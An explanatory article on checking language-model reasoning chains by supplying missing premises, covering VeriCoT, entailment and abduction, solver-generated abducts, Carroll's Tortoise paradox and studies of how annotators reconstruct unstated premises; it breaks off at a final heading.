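# Supplying missing premises when checking the reasoning of language models

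## Why a reasoning step can fail a check without being wrong

A language model, a program trained to predict text, can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Researchers call this a chain of thought, a series of short statements, each based on the question, a document or earlier statements. People check these chains because models can make logical errors and still reach the right answer. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) make this observation in *VeriCoT*, which describes a method for checking chains with formal logic. They add that users in law and medicine care about the reasoning as much as the answer.

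A checker tests whether each step in a chain of reasoning follows from what comes before it. A step can fail because it is wrong, but it can also fail because it relies on something true that the writer left out.

Suppose a model reviewing a firm's unpaid bills writes, "The invoice is dated 3 March, so it was overdue on 10 April." That conclusion also depends on the payment term, the number of days the customer has to pay. The step is right if the term is 30 days, which makes payment due on 2 April, but wrong if it is 60 days, which makes payment due on 2 May. Some checkers generate the missing premise and pass the step if it then follows. A checker that supplies "30 days" would pass the invoice step even if the contract gives the customer 60.

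### Steps, entailment and soundness

A step is one inference, with the premises it uses and the conclusion it draws. The premises entail the conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true. An argument fails if it has a counterexample, a situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is not (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logical Consequence*, 2005). In the invoice example, the 60-day contract is a counterexample.

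A step is valid when its premises entail its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a sound argument as a valid one whose premises are all true. Adding the payment term to the invoice step ("dated 3 March, payable within 30 days, still unpaid on 10 April, so overdue on 10 April") makes it valid no matter what the contract says, but it is sound only if the contract gives 30 days. Logic can establish that the step is valid, but someone has to check the contract to know whether it is sound.

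Validity also has a strict sense, in which a conclusion must follow from the form of the sentences alone. Anyone who understands the words can see that the argument "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, therefore Peter is Greg's cousin" holds, but many philosophers deny that it is deductively valid because it depends on the meaning of "cousin." This matters for software because "cousin" is only a label in a set of logical formulas, and the conclusion does not follow unless some formula connects that label to mothers and brothers. If no formula does, the definition of "cousin" is a missing premise, even though readers already know it.

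### How a checker tests a step

One way to test a step is to ask another language model whether it follows. Feng and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 that does this for every step in a chain. The method needs no translation, and the second model has a lot of background knowledge. That knowledge is also a weakness, because the model may pass the invoice step by assuming the customary 30 days, and its grade will not show that assumption unless the prompt asks for an explanation.

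The other way is to translate the sentences into logical formulas, which is called formalization, and then run a solver, a program that decides whether formulas entail or contradict one another. Feng and colleagues use a language model to translate the sentences into SMT-LIB, a standard notation that covers logic with arithmetic, and use Z3 as the solver.

Their worked example concerns a boy, Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The second step of the chain is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", which becomes the formula age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. A human reader would accept this step, but the formulas so far record only a birth year and a household. The translating model has to declare a new symbol for age, and nothing ties that symbol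 to the birth year, so the formulas allow Charlie to be 40. The step follows only after the checker adds a general premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Then 2023 − 2005 gives 18, and Z3 confirms the step.

### Entailed, contradicted, neither

Suppose F is the set of formulas accepted so far and s is the formula of the new step. The solver can search for a situation in which everything in F is true and s is false, and for one in which everything in F is true and s is also true. If it proves that no situation of the first kind exists, F entails s (written F ⊨ s). If it proves that no situation of the second kind exists, F contradicts s (F ⊨ ¬s). If both kinds exist, s is consistent with F but does not follow from it, and the verdict is "neither".

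(If neither kind exists, F contradicts itself and entails everything, true or false. This is one reason why Feng and colleagues throw out any candidate premise that conflicts with what the checker has already accepted.)

For an invoice that is still unpaid on 10 April, the verdicts come out like this:

| Stated premises | Overdue on 10 April? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dated 3 March, 30-day term | In every situation | Entailed |
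| Dated 3 March, 60-day term | In no situation | Contradicted |
| Dated 3 March | Yes for terms up to 37 days, no for longer ones | Neither |

The verdict "neither" means that the formulas neither prove nor contradict the step. That is accurate, but a user can't tell from it whether the step has a basis. The solver returns the same verdict whether the writer read "30 days" in the contract and didn't copy it out, or wrote the same sentence without ever opening the contract.

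Missing premises can also keep a checker from labeling a wrong step "contradicted". Feng and colleagues remark that if the chain had claimed "Charlie is at most 15", their method would report an inconsistency, because the premise about ages contradicts the claim. But their formalization of that premise only puts Charlie's age at 18 or less, which is compatible with 15 or less. To refute the claim, the checker also needs a lower bound, such as "a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth, minus one", which would make Charlie 17 or 18. Without it, the false claim gets the verdict "neither", as the true one did before the checker added its premise.

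Some steps are classed as "neither" because they were never meant to be conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of John, who lives in Chelsea, where most people are rich. It is reasonable to infer that John is rich, but the premises do not entail it, since he may belong to the minority. Adding the premise "everyone in Chelsea is rich" would make the step valid, but that premise is false. It is better to change the conclusion to "John is probably rich".

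A step can also fail in translation, either because the translating model misreads a sentence or because the sentence does not fit the available logic. Feng and colleagues label the second kind of failure "untranslatable", and they allow up to three rounds of adding vocabulary before giving up on a step. They call a step "ungrounded" when the method looks for supporting premises and cannot find enough. Ungrounded steps were the most common type of failure in their experiments, which they take as a sign that models assume too much. They may well be right, but a good step would get the same label if the generating model failed to come up with its missing premise, so the count alone does not show how many of these steps were actually bad.

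### Why so much goes unsaid

An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme. Aristotle's classic reason for leaving premises out, given in the *Rhetoric*, is that a speaker can omit a premise that everyone knows, "for the hearer can add it himself" (translation from Perseus). For example, to prove that the celebrated athlete Dorieus won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker only has to say that he won at the Olympic games, because everybody knows what the prize is there.

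According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, Aristotle did not mean to define the enthymeme by its missing premise. He was advising speakers to choose premises that a public audience already accepts and to keep the chain short enough for it to follow. Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Enthymemes, Argumentation Schemes and Topics*, side with a minority of scholars who think he had in mind arguments from what holds for the most part, which exceptions can defeat. On that reading, the argument about John in Chelsea is close to a model enthymeme. They grant that logic textbooks long ago settled on the other sense, an argument that becomes valid once someone supplies the missing part, and this is the sense that matters for checking steps. One of their textbook examples is "The corporate tax should be abolished; it encourages waste and high prices." The missing premise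 is that whatever encourages waste and high prices should be abolished. Adding it makes the argument valid, but a reader who agreed with everything stated might still object to the unstated premise.

Listeners usually fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid without noticing. Some philosophers of language hold that understanding an utterance means finding the best explanation of why the speaker said it. When the words convey too little or seem irrelevant, hearers use shared expectations about conversation, such as that people try to be relevant and informative, to fill in the rest. Speakers can count on this, and spelling everything out would be tedious for both sides. Language models learn from text that people wrote for one another, so their chains of reasoning probably have the same gaps.

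Aristotle allows a speaker to leave out a premise only if it is well known, as the prize at Olympia was. The fact that a father is a parent is also well known, and Feng and colleagues give it as an example of common sense that a chain may rely on. The payment term on a particular invoice is set in a contract and is not common knowledge, so a hearer who "adds it himself" is guessing. The solver treats all these omissions alike, because each leaves a premise missing from the formulas.

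### Reasoning back to the premise

Finding a missing premise means reasoning backwards from a conclusion to a claim that would support or explain it. This is called abduction, a term coined by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Igor Douven's *Peirce on Abduction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Peirce's pattern: someone observes a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis, A, were true, C would be unsurprising. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

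In the invoice example, C is that a model has called the bill overdue because of its date, and A is that the payment term is 30 days. Peirce's pattern only gives a reason to suspect A. A checker that adds A to the premises and passes the step has repaired it by treating a suspicion as an accepted fact. The best explanation of why the model wrote the sentence may be that it assumed a 30-day term, and that explanation can be correct even if the contract sets a 60-day term.

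Harry Frankfurt noted in 1958 that A already appears in the pattern's second line, so the pattern cannot be where the idea of A came from. He also objected that infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, too many for the pattern to work as a filter. Douven answers that a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it, and that only a handful may explain it satisfactorily. This distinction is of some help to a philosopher of science, but less to a checker that tests only entailment. The invoice step follows just as surely from a 23-day term as from a 30-day one, and there is almost always some premise that would make a step follow.

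Modern writers mostly use "abduction" in a more demanding sense, inference to the best explanation, in which a hypothesis has to beat its rivals. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, accordingly splits the process into generating hypotheses and then selecting among them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen warned that the selected hypothesis may be merely "the best of a bad lot". A checker that supplies missing premises has this problem if its prompt asks only for premises that support the step. The 60-day term is the true premise, but it will probably never appear among the candidates because it does not support the step.

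Astronomers faced a similar gap in the nineteenth century, when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The prediction also depended on the assumption that there were no further planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed an eighth planet, which reconciled the theory with the observed orbit. The proposal was a convenient guess until observers found Neptune.

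A premise added to a chain of thought is grounded if a reader can trace it to a source document, the question or accepted common knowledge. Feng and colleagues try to ensure this by having a language model judge whether each generated premise is acceptable, but they concede that their method cannot guarantee correct premises. A false repair, which makes a wrong or unsupported step pass the check, can look the same as a good repair in the written chain.

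Users of a checker that supplies missing premises need to know whether it can find the premise a step depends on, and whether a wrong premise can let a bad step pass. If both can happen, they also need a way to tell from the repaired chain which one did.

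## What logic says about missing premises

A wrong premise can let a bad step pass. Whenever the stated premises do not contradict a step, adding some premise will make the step pass, whether the step is good or bad. This follows from the definition of entailment alone, so proving it doesn't require an experiment.

### The abduction problem

Write P for the stated premises, joined by "and" into one claim, and C for the conclusion of the step. Suppose that P does not entail C. The abduction problem is to find a claim A that meets two conditions:

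1. P and A together entail C.
2. P and A are consistent, which means that at least one situation makes both of them true.

The second condition rules out premises that contradict P, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. Without this condition, "the invoice is not dated 3 March" would repair the invoice step.

*Abduction as Deductive Saturation*, a study of abduction in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), traces these conditions to the philosopher Carl Hempel's account of explanation. It adds a third condition from the same tradition, that A must not entail C by itself. Most philosophers of science have since given up Hempel's account because they think explaining a fact takes more than entailing it. His conditions still suit a checker because a solver can test each one.

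### The weakest premise that will do

For any step from a premise P to a conclusion C, one candidate for the missing premise is the conditional "if P then C". Logicians treat this conditional as false only when P is true and C is false, so it is true whenever P is false.

A premise A meets condition 1 exactly when A entails "if P then C". The proof has two halves:

- Suppose that P and A together entail C, and take any situation in which A is true. If P is also true there, then C is true, and so is the conditional. If P is false there, the conditional is true automatically. So A entails the conditional.
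- Suppose that A entails the conditional, and take any situation in which P and A are both true. The conditional is then true and so is P, which makes C true. So P and A together entail C.

The conditional entails itself, so it meets condition 1. Every other premise that meets condition 1 also entails the conditional and therefore claims at least as much. The conditional is thus the weakest premise that meets condition 1.

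The conditional "if P then C" meets condition 2, consistency with P, exactly when P does not refute C, that is, when C is not false in every situation where P is true. This is because P and the conditional are both true in exactly the situations in which P and C are both true. If P does refute C, no other premise A can meet both conditions, because P, A and therefore C would all have to be true in some situation.

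*Abduction as Deductive Saturation* proves the same results for propositional logic by breaking P and C down into their simplest parts. The argument from situations is more general and also covers the logic with arithmetic that solvers such as Z3 use.

This means a checker can repair any step whose verdict is "neither". It can also repair the opposite of that step, because P does not refute "not C" either. For example, one premise will make "the invoice was overdue" follow, and another will make "the invoice was not overdue" follow.

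### Three repairs of the invoice step

Let P be three claims: the invoice is dated 3 March, it was still unpaid on 10 April, and an unpaid invoice is overdue once its payment term has run out. C is "the invoice was overdue on 10 April". Here are three premises that a checker might add:

| Added premise | Entails C together with P? | Consistent with P? | If the contract gives 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
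| The payment term is 30 days | Yes | Yes | False |
| If P, then the invoice was overdue on 10 April | Yes | Yes | False |
| The invoice was overdue on 10 April | Yes | Yes | False |

All three pass, and all three are false under a 60-day contract. The last two are equivalent when P is true, because the conditional is then true exactly when C is. A reader who wonders whether the invoice was overdue learns nothing from either of them, but can look up whether the payment term is 30 days.

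The consistency test doesn't catch the false premises because the contract is not part of P. If someone adds "the payment term is 60 days" to P, then P refutes C and no repair is possible. The test catches only claims that conflict with premises the checker already has.

The test can even lead the checker to flag a correct statement. Suppose the contract gives 60 days, but the checker adds "30 days" as a premise to pass the first step and keeps it for the rest of the chain. If the chain later states, correctly, that the customer has until 2 May to pay, the checker will find a contradiction and flag that statement.

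A pass after repair is therefore not by itself evidence that the step was good. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and a checker that could always find a repair would pass every "neither" step, good or bad. Real checkers sometimes fail to find a premise. If they fail more often on bad steps than on good ones, a pass would be some evidence that the step was good, but we can't tell from logic alone whether they do.

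Asking for more candidates does not solve the problem. If P does not entail C, there is a situation in which P is true and C is false. Every premise that would repair the step is false in that situation, since otherwise C would be true there. So however many repairs a checker collects, they could all be false while the stated premises are true. *Abduction as Deductive Saturation* includes a version of this result, which makes van Fraassen's worry about "the best of a bad lot" precise by showing that the lot never covers all the possibilities.

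### Restrictions on what a checker may add

Logicians usually narrow the bare definition because it allows so many premises. Each of the usual restrictions rules out some useless premises, but none requires a premise to be true.

A common restriction is a fixed vocabulary, a list of claims that may serve as hypotheses. In medical diagnosis the list might contain diseases. For invoices it might contain only sentences of the form "the payment term is n days". The bare conditional and the restated conclusion are then excluded. The 30-day term still repairs the step, as does any other term up to 37 days. But if the list contains only the terms the firm uses, and those are 45 and 60 days, the step has no repair. With a list like that, a pass is informative, and how informative depends on who drew up the list and what they based it on.

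*Abduction as Deductive Saturation* starts from a different vocabulary, the elementary sentences that already occur in P and C. This keeps the search finite, but it can exclude the premise that is needed. If the formulas contain only one symbol for "dated 3 March" and one for "overdue", they can express the bare conditional but not a payment term. The paper also covers hypotheses with new symbols, but it acknowledges that deductive logic cannot anticipate which new information a reasoner will bring in. In its opening example, taken from Peirce, that information is background knowledge. Peirce landed at a port in a Turkish province and met a man on horseback, with four horsemen around him holding a canopy over his head. From what he already knew about provinces, Peirce inferred that the man was the governor, because he could think of nobody else who would receive such an honor.

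Minimality requires that a premise contain nothing superfluous. It rules out "the payment term is 30 days and the customer is based in Leeds", since the first half is enough. This resembles the simplicity that philosophers look for in an explanation. According to Salimi and colleagues, Gilbert Harman, who introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, thought that choosing between hypotheses depends on simplicity, plausibility, explanatory scope and freedom from ad hoc elements, but did not explain these criteria. None of the logical restrictions captures plausibility. "The payment term is 2 days" is as minimal as "the payment term is 30 days", although a 2-day term would be unusual.

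Logicians also disagree about whether to prefer the weakest premise that works or a more specific one. The weakest is the safest, because every premise that works entails it, so it is true if any of them is. But unless the premise is restricted to a given vocabulary, the weakest one is just the conditional "if the stated premises are true, then the conclusion is true". A preference for specific premises also needs a restricted vocabulary to be useful, because the most specific premise would otherwise be a complete description of one situation.

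The two aims can be combined. The weakest claim about the payment term that repairs the invoice step is "the payment term is at most 37 days". A reader can check this premise against the contract as easily as "the payment term is 30 days", and it is less likely to mislead. If the contract gives 14 days, the invoice was overdue but the 30-day premise is false, so a reviewer who rejected the step for that reason would be rejecting a correct conclusion.

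The last restriction, the third of the conditions that go back to Hempel, bans restating the conclusion. It removes "the invoice was overdue on 10 April" from the table but leaves the bare conditional. The conditional does not entail C by itself, because if the invoice had a different date and was not overdue, the conditional would be true and C would be false.

According to *Abduction as Deductive Saturation*, the ban removes the conditional only when P must be true if C is false. One example is the step "Ann or Bo signed the contract, so Ann did not sign it." The premise is true if Ann signed, so it gives no support to the conclusion that she did not. The conditional "if Ann or Bo signed, Ann did not" is equivalent to "Ann did not sign", and every other premise that would make the step valid, such as "only Bo signed", also entails the conclusion. The ban therefore leaves no way to repair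 this step, which is the right result. However, few bad steps have this flaw, and the invoice step does not.

### The weakest premise and the expected one

Even when the weakest premise is informative, it may not be the one a person would supply. Suppose a chain contains the step "Ann or Bo signed the contract, so Bo signed it." The weakest premise that repairs it is "if Ann signed, Bo did too", but the premise that comes to mind is "Ann did not sign". *Abduction as Deductive Saturation* opens with this pattern to show that the deductively minimal hypothesis may not be one that a rational agent would be expected to select.

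The paper gives a procedure for getting from one to the other. For the signatures it runs as follows:

1. Split the premise into its cases: either Ann signed or Bo signed.
2. Check which cases already give the conclusion. The case in which Bo signed does, so the procedure marks the sentence "Bo signed" as redundant.
3. Take the case that remains open, in which Ann signed and Bo has yet to. The weakest premise closes it with "if Ann signed, Bo did too".
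4. Delete the redundant sentence. What remains is "Ann did not sign".

There are up to 2ᵏ ways to delete some or all of k redundant sentences. Of the results that meet all three conditions, the procedure keeps those with the most deleted. For each of the twenty problems listed in the paper, it returns the hypothesis listed there as expected.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the expectations come from the paper itself, not from a study with participants. The paper offers its procedure as a standard for what a rational agent should select. How people actually reconstruct an unstated premise and when it is fair to attribute one to a speaker are separate questions.

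The expected premise is also more likely to be false. If both Ann and Bo signed, then "Ann did not sign" is false, even though the conclusion and the weakest premise are true. A checker that selects natural-sounding premises will sometimes attach a false premise to a correct step.

The procedure does not help with the invoice example in its simplest form, which has one sentence for the date and one for "overdue". Neither sentence is redundant, so the procedure deletes nothing and returns the conditional "if the invoice is dated 3 March, it was overdue on 10 April". It can simplify what the stated premises already contain, but it cannot supply the payment term.

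### What the search costs

If A is unrestricted, a repair exists exactly when P and C can be true together, which a solver can check in one query. Restricting A to a fixed vocabulary makes it much harder to tell whether a repair exists. Twenty allowed claims give 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and a combination counts as a repair only if it passes both an entailment test and a consistency test.

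In 1995, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed that, in propositional logic, deciding whether some combination of allowed hypotheses explains a given fact is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can verify quickly. In abduction, even verifying a proposed solution requires a hard search, because the program must establish that no counterexample exists. If P consists only of rules in which several facts lead to at most one other, the problem is only NP-complete.

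These are worst cases, and a reasoning step with five premises may be easy. The contrast still matters when designing a checker, because the easier version of the problem is the one that always has a trivial repair. Logic with quantifiers ("every", "some") is harder still, since no program can decide entailment in all cases.

cvc5, a widely used solver, can search for missing premises, which its users call abducts. Its method is syntax-guided synthesis, in which a grammar specifies the formulas that may count as solutions. The basic procedure goes through the formulas of the grammar one at a time, usually from short to long. Suppose that the grammar allows comparisons between the payment term and a number:

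1. The program tries "the term is at least 30 days". The solver finds a situation in which P and this premise are true and C is false, for instance a 60-day term. The program discards the premise and saves the situation.
2. It tries "the term is at least 45 days". This is true in the saved situation, so the program discards it without asking the solver again.
3. It tries "the term is at most 30 days". This is false in the saved situation, the solver finds no new counterexample, and the premise is consistent with P. The program returns it.

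The program can then keep searching, and whenever a new solution covers a situation that the old one missed, join the two with "or". Each addition weakens the result, which here moves toward "at most 37 days". A faster variant uses "and" to combine formulas it has already tried, but it tends to return stronger premises than the step needs.

*Proof Assistance and Repair in Crux*, from the software company Galois, gives a practical example. Galois' tool Crux checks programs written in C, C++ and Rust. In the example, a programmer claims that x + 1 is greater than x for every 32-bit whole number x. The claim is false because the largest such number, 4,294,967,295, wraps around to 0 when the computer adds 1. Crux reports a counterexample, and cvc5 then proposes two premises, either of which would make the claim provable. One is that x is less than 1, which leaves only x = 0. The other is that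 x is less than 4,294,967,295, which excludes only the value for which the claim fails.

Both premises meet the definition, though Galois considers the restriction to 0 unhelpful for proving a general property. The other premise shows the programmer's mistake. A checker that added either premise and passed the step would pass a claim that is false as stated. Crux instead leaves the claim marked as disproved and lists the premises as suggestions.

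Galois attributes much of the difference to the grammar. If the grammar is too broad, the solver spends time on formulas that no user wants, such as ones that divide x by something. If it contains too many constants, the solver quickly finds correct but useless premises that fix a variable to one value.

The documentation of SBV, Levent Erkok's library for using solvers from the programming language Haskell, has an even smaller example. The premise is x ≥ 0 and the goal is x + y ≥ 2. cvc5 returns four abducts:

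- y = 2
- y = 1 and x ≥ 1
- x ≥ 1 and y = x
- y is at least 1 and at most 2x

The fourth covers every whole-number case allowed by the second and third, but it leaves out some cases allowed by the first, such as x = 0 and y = 2. All four leave out x = 0 and y = 3, which also satisfies the goal. Nothing in the problem indicates which of them, if any, the writer had in mind.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

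The bare conditional has another defect, which Lewis Carroll described in his 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to the piece, also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, reports that the dialogue appeared in the journal *Mind* and drew no published response in Carroll's lifetime. Logicians had replied at once to an earlier logical puzzle of his. Philosophers now consider the dialogue a classic of the philosophy of logic.

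Achilles has two premises from geometry: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He concludes that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion, and asks Achilles to persuade him. Achilles asks him to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this, has Achilles write it down as a third premise, and still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants that as well, and the list never ends because each new premise requires another.

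Achilles lacks an inference. A reasoner has to apply a rule such as "from P and 'if P then C', infer C", and writing the rule down as another premise only gives the reasoner one more sentence to apply a rule to. Every checker must therefore have some built-in rules. Z3 has them for arithmetic, but not for words such as "cousin". Designers can choose which rules to build in, but they can't remove the need for built-in rules by adding premises.

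Repair can still be useful despite the regress. A solver applies rules of inference, unlike the Tortoise, so adding one conditional is enough to make it pass a step. The regress also does not affect ordinary facts that a writer left out. The payment term, for example, is not a rule of inference, and the argument about the invoice is complete once someone has stated the term and confirmed it in the contract.

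Achilles's two premises already entail his conclusion, so the conditional he writes down is true in every situation and adds no information. The conditional for the invoice does add information, since it is false under a 60-day contract. But it does so only by assuming the payment term, which a reader would need to check, without stating it.

A checker that asks a language model for "the unstated assumption" behind every step can run into Carroll's problem even on valid steps. The model has to give some answer, and it can always give "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". Running the solver first avoids this, because a step that the solver finds entailed needs no added premise. For the remaining steps, adding "if P then C" as a premise doesn't help a person who doubts that C follows from P, because they have the same reason to doubt the added premise.

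## How people reconstruct unstated premises

Many premises could fill a gap in an argument, but readers seldom notice that they are choosing one. Most people who read that an invoice dated 3 March was overdue on 10 April will think of a 30-day payment term, and hardly anyone will think of a 23-day term, which would also make it overdue. Argument theorists, who study reasoning in ordinary language, have proposed rules for this choice but still disagree about them. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Trudy Govier asks which arguments have missing premises and how to determine what those premises are, and writes that nobody has answered either question.

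### Rules for choosing a premise

The best-known rule is the principle of charity, under which an interpreter chooses the reading that makes the argument strongest. For the invoice, this favors a 30-day term over an unusual 2-day one.

The most charitable premise may not be the one the speaker had in mind. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, discuss a person who refuses a COVID vaccine "because one day I want to have babies". They reconstruct the missing premise as "Vaccines cause infertility", which is false. A charitable reader might instead supply "nobody has shown that the vaccine is safe for people who want children", which is easier to defend.

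Some theorists also require that the completed argument be deductively valid. Pastor and Oostdijk recall that Govier and the philosopher David Hitchcock both objected that the bare conditional always meets this requirement. Other theorists allow weaker links, like the one in the argument about John in Chelsea. For the invoice, the missing premise might then be "bills unpaid for 38 days are usually overdue", and the conclusion would be that the invoice is probably overdue. A 60-day contract would be an exception to that premise without making it false.

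Douglas Walton's argumentation schemes are a catalog of such weaker links, common patterns of reasoning that hold unless something defeats them. In one scheme, a person in a position to know about a subject asserts something about it, so the assertion is presumably true. Pastor and Oostdijk apply this scheme to a tweet that cites Deborah Birx, a former White House coronavirus coordinator, as evidence that a claim about vaccines was never proven. The missing premise is that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. The scheme narrows the search by indicating what kind of premise to look for.

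Hitchcock, in *The problem of missing premisses*, describes the usual view that an argument with a gap has an unexpressed premise. He has argued elsewhere that people leave out premises less often than this view implies. In many such arguments, he thinks, the arguer relies instead on a rule of inference about the subject matter, such as "infer from a bill's age that it is overdue". This fits Carroll's point that a reasoner needs rules as well as premises. A checker still has to test the rule, since a 60-day contract is a counterexample to it as well as to the corresponding premise.

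Hitchcock also reports that Robert Ennis distinguished three kinds of implicit assumption in 1982. Backups support a stated premise, as "the clerk copied the date correctly" supports the date on the invoice. Presuppositions are claims a premise needs in order to make sense, such as that the invoice exists. Gap-fillers, such as the payment term, make the conclusion follow. A gap-filler can be something the argument needs or something the arguer used. The invoice step needs a term of at most 37 days. To find out which term the writer used, a reader would need evidence about the writer, such as how the same review treats other bills.

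The rules lead to different premises for the invoice:

| Rule | Premise | If the contract gives 14 days | If it gives 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | The term is 30 days | False, though the bill was overdue | False |
| What the argument needs | The term is at most 37 days | True | False |
| What the writer used | Whatever term the writer had in mind | True only if the writer had 14 days in mind | True only if the writer had 60 days in mind and miscounted |
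| A weaker link | Bills this old are usually overdue | Can be true | Can be true, though this bill was not overdue |

Paglieri and Woods (2011), in *Enthymematic parsimony*, explain unstated premises without the principle of charity, though they accept some versions of it. People limit their effort according to their goals, so they leave out what is not worth saying. For the invoice, this suggests that the missing premise is whatever term the writer could expect the reader to know. If everyone at the firm knows that its contracts give 60 days, the premise is "60 days" and the step is a mistake. To rescue the argument, a charitable reader would have to ignore what everyone at the firm knows. In a companion paper, *Enthymemes* (2010), Paglieri and Woods note a widely held condition on reconstruction, that the restored statements must make the argument good in some respect in which it was bad.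 A reader who insists on that condition will never conclude that the writer simply made a mistake.

### Charity and checking

Reading an argument charitably helps when the goal is to work out what its author meant, because the argument's quality is some evidence of that. If a reading makes a careful writer look foolish, the reader has probably misunderstood. A checker instead has to find out whether the argument is good. If it reads a step charitably and then reports that the step is good, it has assumed what it was supposed to test.

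An uncharitable reconstruction refutes only a straw man, a distorted version of the argument that is easier to attack. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a warning by Walton and his co-authors that anyone who attributes unstated assumptions to an arguer can be accused of attacking a straw man. For example, a checker could supply the premise "the payment term is 2 days", find that the contract gives 30, and reject a correct step because of a premise that nobody relied on.

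This is a good reason to be charitable before rejecting a step, but the checker should still look at the contract before accepting a premise. The weakest claim about the term that would make the step work is "at most 37 days". Testing that claim avoids the straw man, because if it is false, no other claim about the term could save the step. Even if it is true, the writer may have been guessing, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on that writer for the next invoice.

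Brun and Rott (2013) treat the interpretation of enthymemes as a problem of revising beliefs and find that reconstruction typically has no unique outcome. Studies in which people write down the missing premises support this finding.

### What people write when asked to fill a gap

Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, hired three annotators to supply missing premises. The material was 500 pairs from a debate website, 125 each on marijuana, gay rights, abortion and Barack Obama. Each pair matched a sentence from a user's post with a main claim that earlier annotators had chosen for it. The three annotators wrote whatever premises would lead from the sentence to the claim, with no further instructions. They could also mark a pair as not matching or as needing no premise.

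The three annotators differed a great deal. They wrote an average of 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 premises per gap, and their premises for the same pair had, on average, only 32% of their words in common. The annotator who wrote the most premises declined to connect 1.2% of the pairs, and the one who wrote the fewest declined 14.5%.

Word overlap is a crude measure because two people can word the same premise differently, but some of the differences were in substance. One user predicted that marijuana would bring a few hours of empathy and then paranoia that "would surely bring about WWIII". The matched claim was that legalizing marijuana causes crime. One annotator connected the two claims with six premises, including "Paranoia causes war" and "Aggression is a crime". Another used only one, that marijuana leads to irrational paranoia, which can lead to crime. Neither annotator necessarily believed these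 premises, since their task was to connect the two claims. A language model that has to justify a given step is in much the same position.

Boltužić and Šnajder classified 50 of the marijuana premises themselves. They judged 62% to be general truths or widely accepted beliefs, and 38% to be claims that only supporters of the conclusion would accept. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the sample is typical, more than a third of the supplied premises fail Aristotle's test that everyone already knows them. They also concede that the supplied premises may not be the ones the users had in mind, since the annotators neither wrote the posts nor chose the main claims.

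Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* that the analysis was preliminary because the responses varied widely. *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019), which presents a later corpus, contrasts its own method with the lack of instructions. Tighter instructions might therefore help annotators agree more, and Pastor and Oostdijk's study gives some idea of how much.

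Pastor and Oostdijk's collection has 1,482 tweets, 1,169 about COVID-19 and 313 about immigration. Five annotators worked on it over four months, with at least three independently annotating each tweet, and two validators then reviewed the results. Annotators first decided whether a tweet left out a premise, a conclusion or neither. They then split the argument into premises and a conclusion, wrote out the missing part and stated the scheme connecting the premises to the conclusion. The missing part had to take a stance on one of the two topics, and the tweet had to state at least two parts of the argument explicitly. The completed argument also had to entail its conclusion, but Pastor and Oostdijk used entailment only to check that nothing was still missing. They relied on the scheme and the guidelines to narrow down the candidates for the missing part.

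The final labels were "none" for 980 tweets, "implicit premise" for 439 and "implicit conclusion" for 63. Pastor and Oostdijk measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Outside a reference set that all five annotators labeled, alpha was 0.453 for the three labels and 0.516 for the simpler question of whether anything was missing. Across batches, alpha for the three labels ranged from 0.218 to 0.753. Pastor and Oostdijk attributed this variation mainly to which annotators worked on a batch.

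Instructions helped in an earlier training phase with three students. Alpha on the simpler question rose from 0.018 in the first set to 0.454 in the third, as the students had to write out the argument's structure and the guidelines defined the topics more narrowly. It fell to 0.310 in the fourth set, and Pastor and Oostdijk then dropped one student whose work was erratic. Fatigue was also a problem in the main study, where annotators reported that their work got worse after about two hours a day.

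These figures compare labels, so two annotators count as agreeing if both mark a premise as missing, even if they write different premises. One tweet accused officials of using false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children. One annotator added the premise that such conduct is an outrage that calls for action, another added that manipulating data while suppressing scrutiny serves an agenda of control, and a third found nothing missing. Agreement on the content of the premises would probably be lower than agreement on the labels.

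Pastor and Oostdijk attribute some disagreement to the difficulty of the task and some to legitimate differences in interpretation. In a preliminary test, a classifier trained on labels that preserved the disagreement found 70.6% of the tweets that had something missing, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority labels. The test set had only 149 tweets, and the two classifiers also differed in their training objective. Even so, if trained people reconstruct the same short text differently, a machine-proposed premise is not wrong just because it differs from one person's answer.

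### Premises written by a language model

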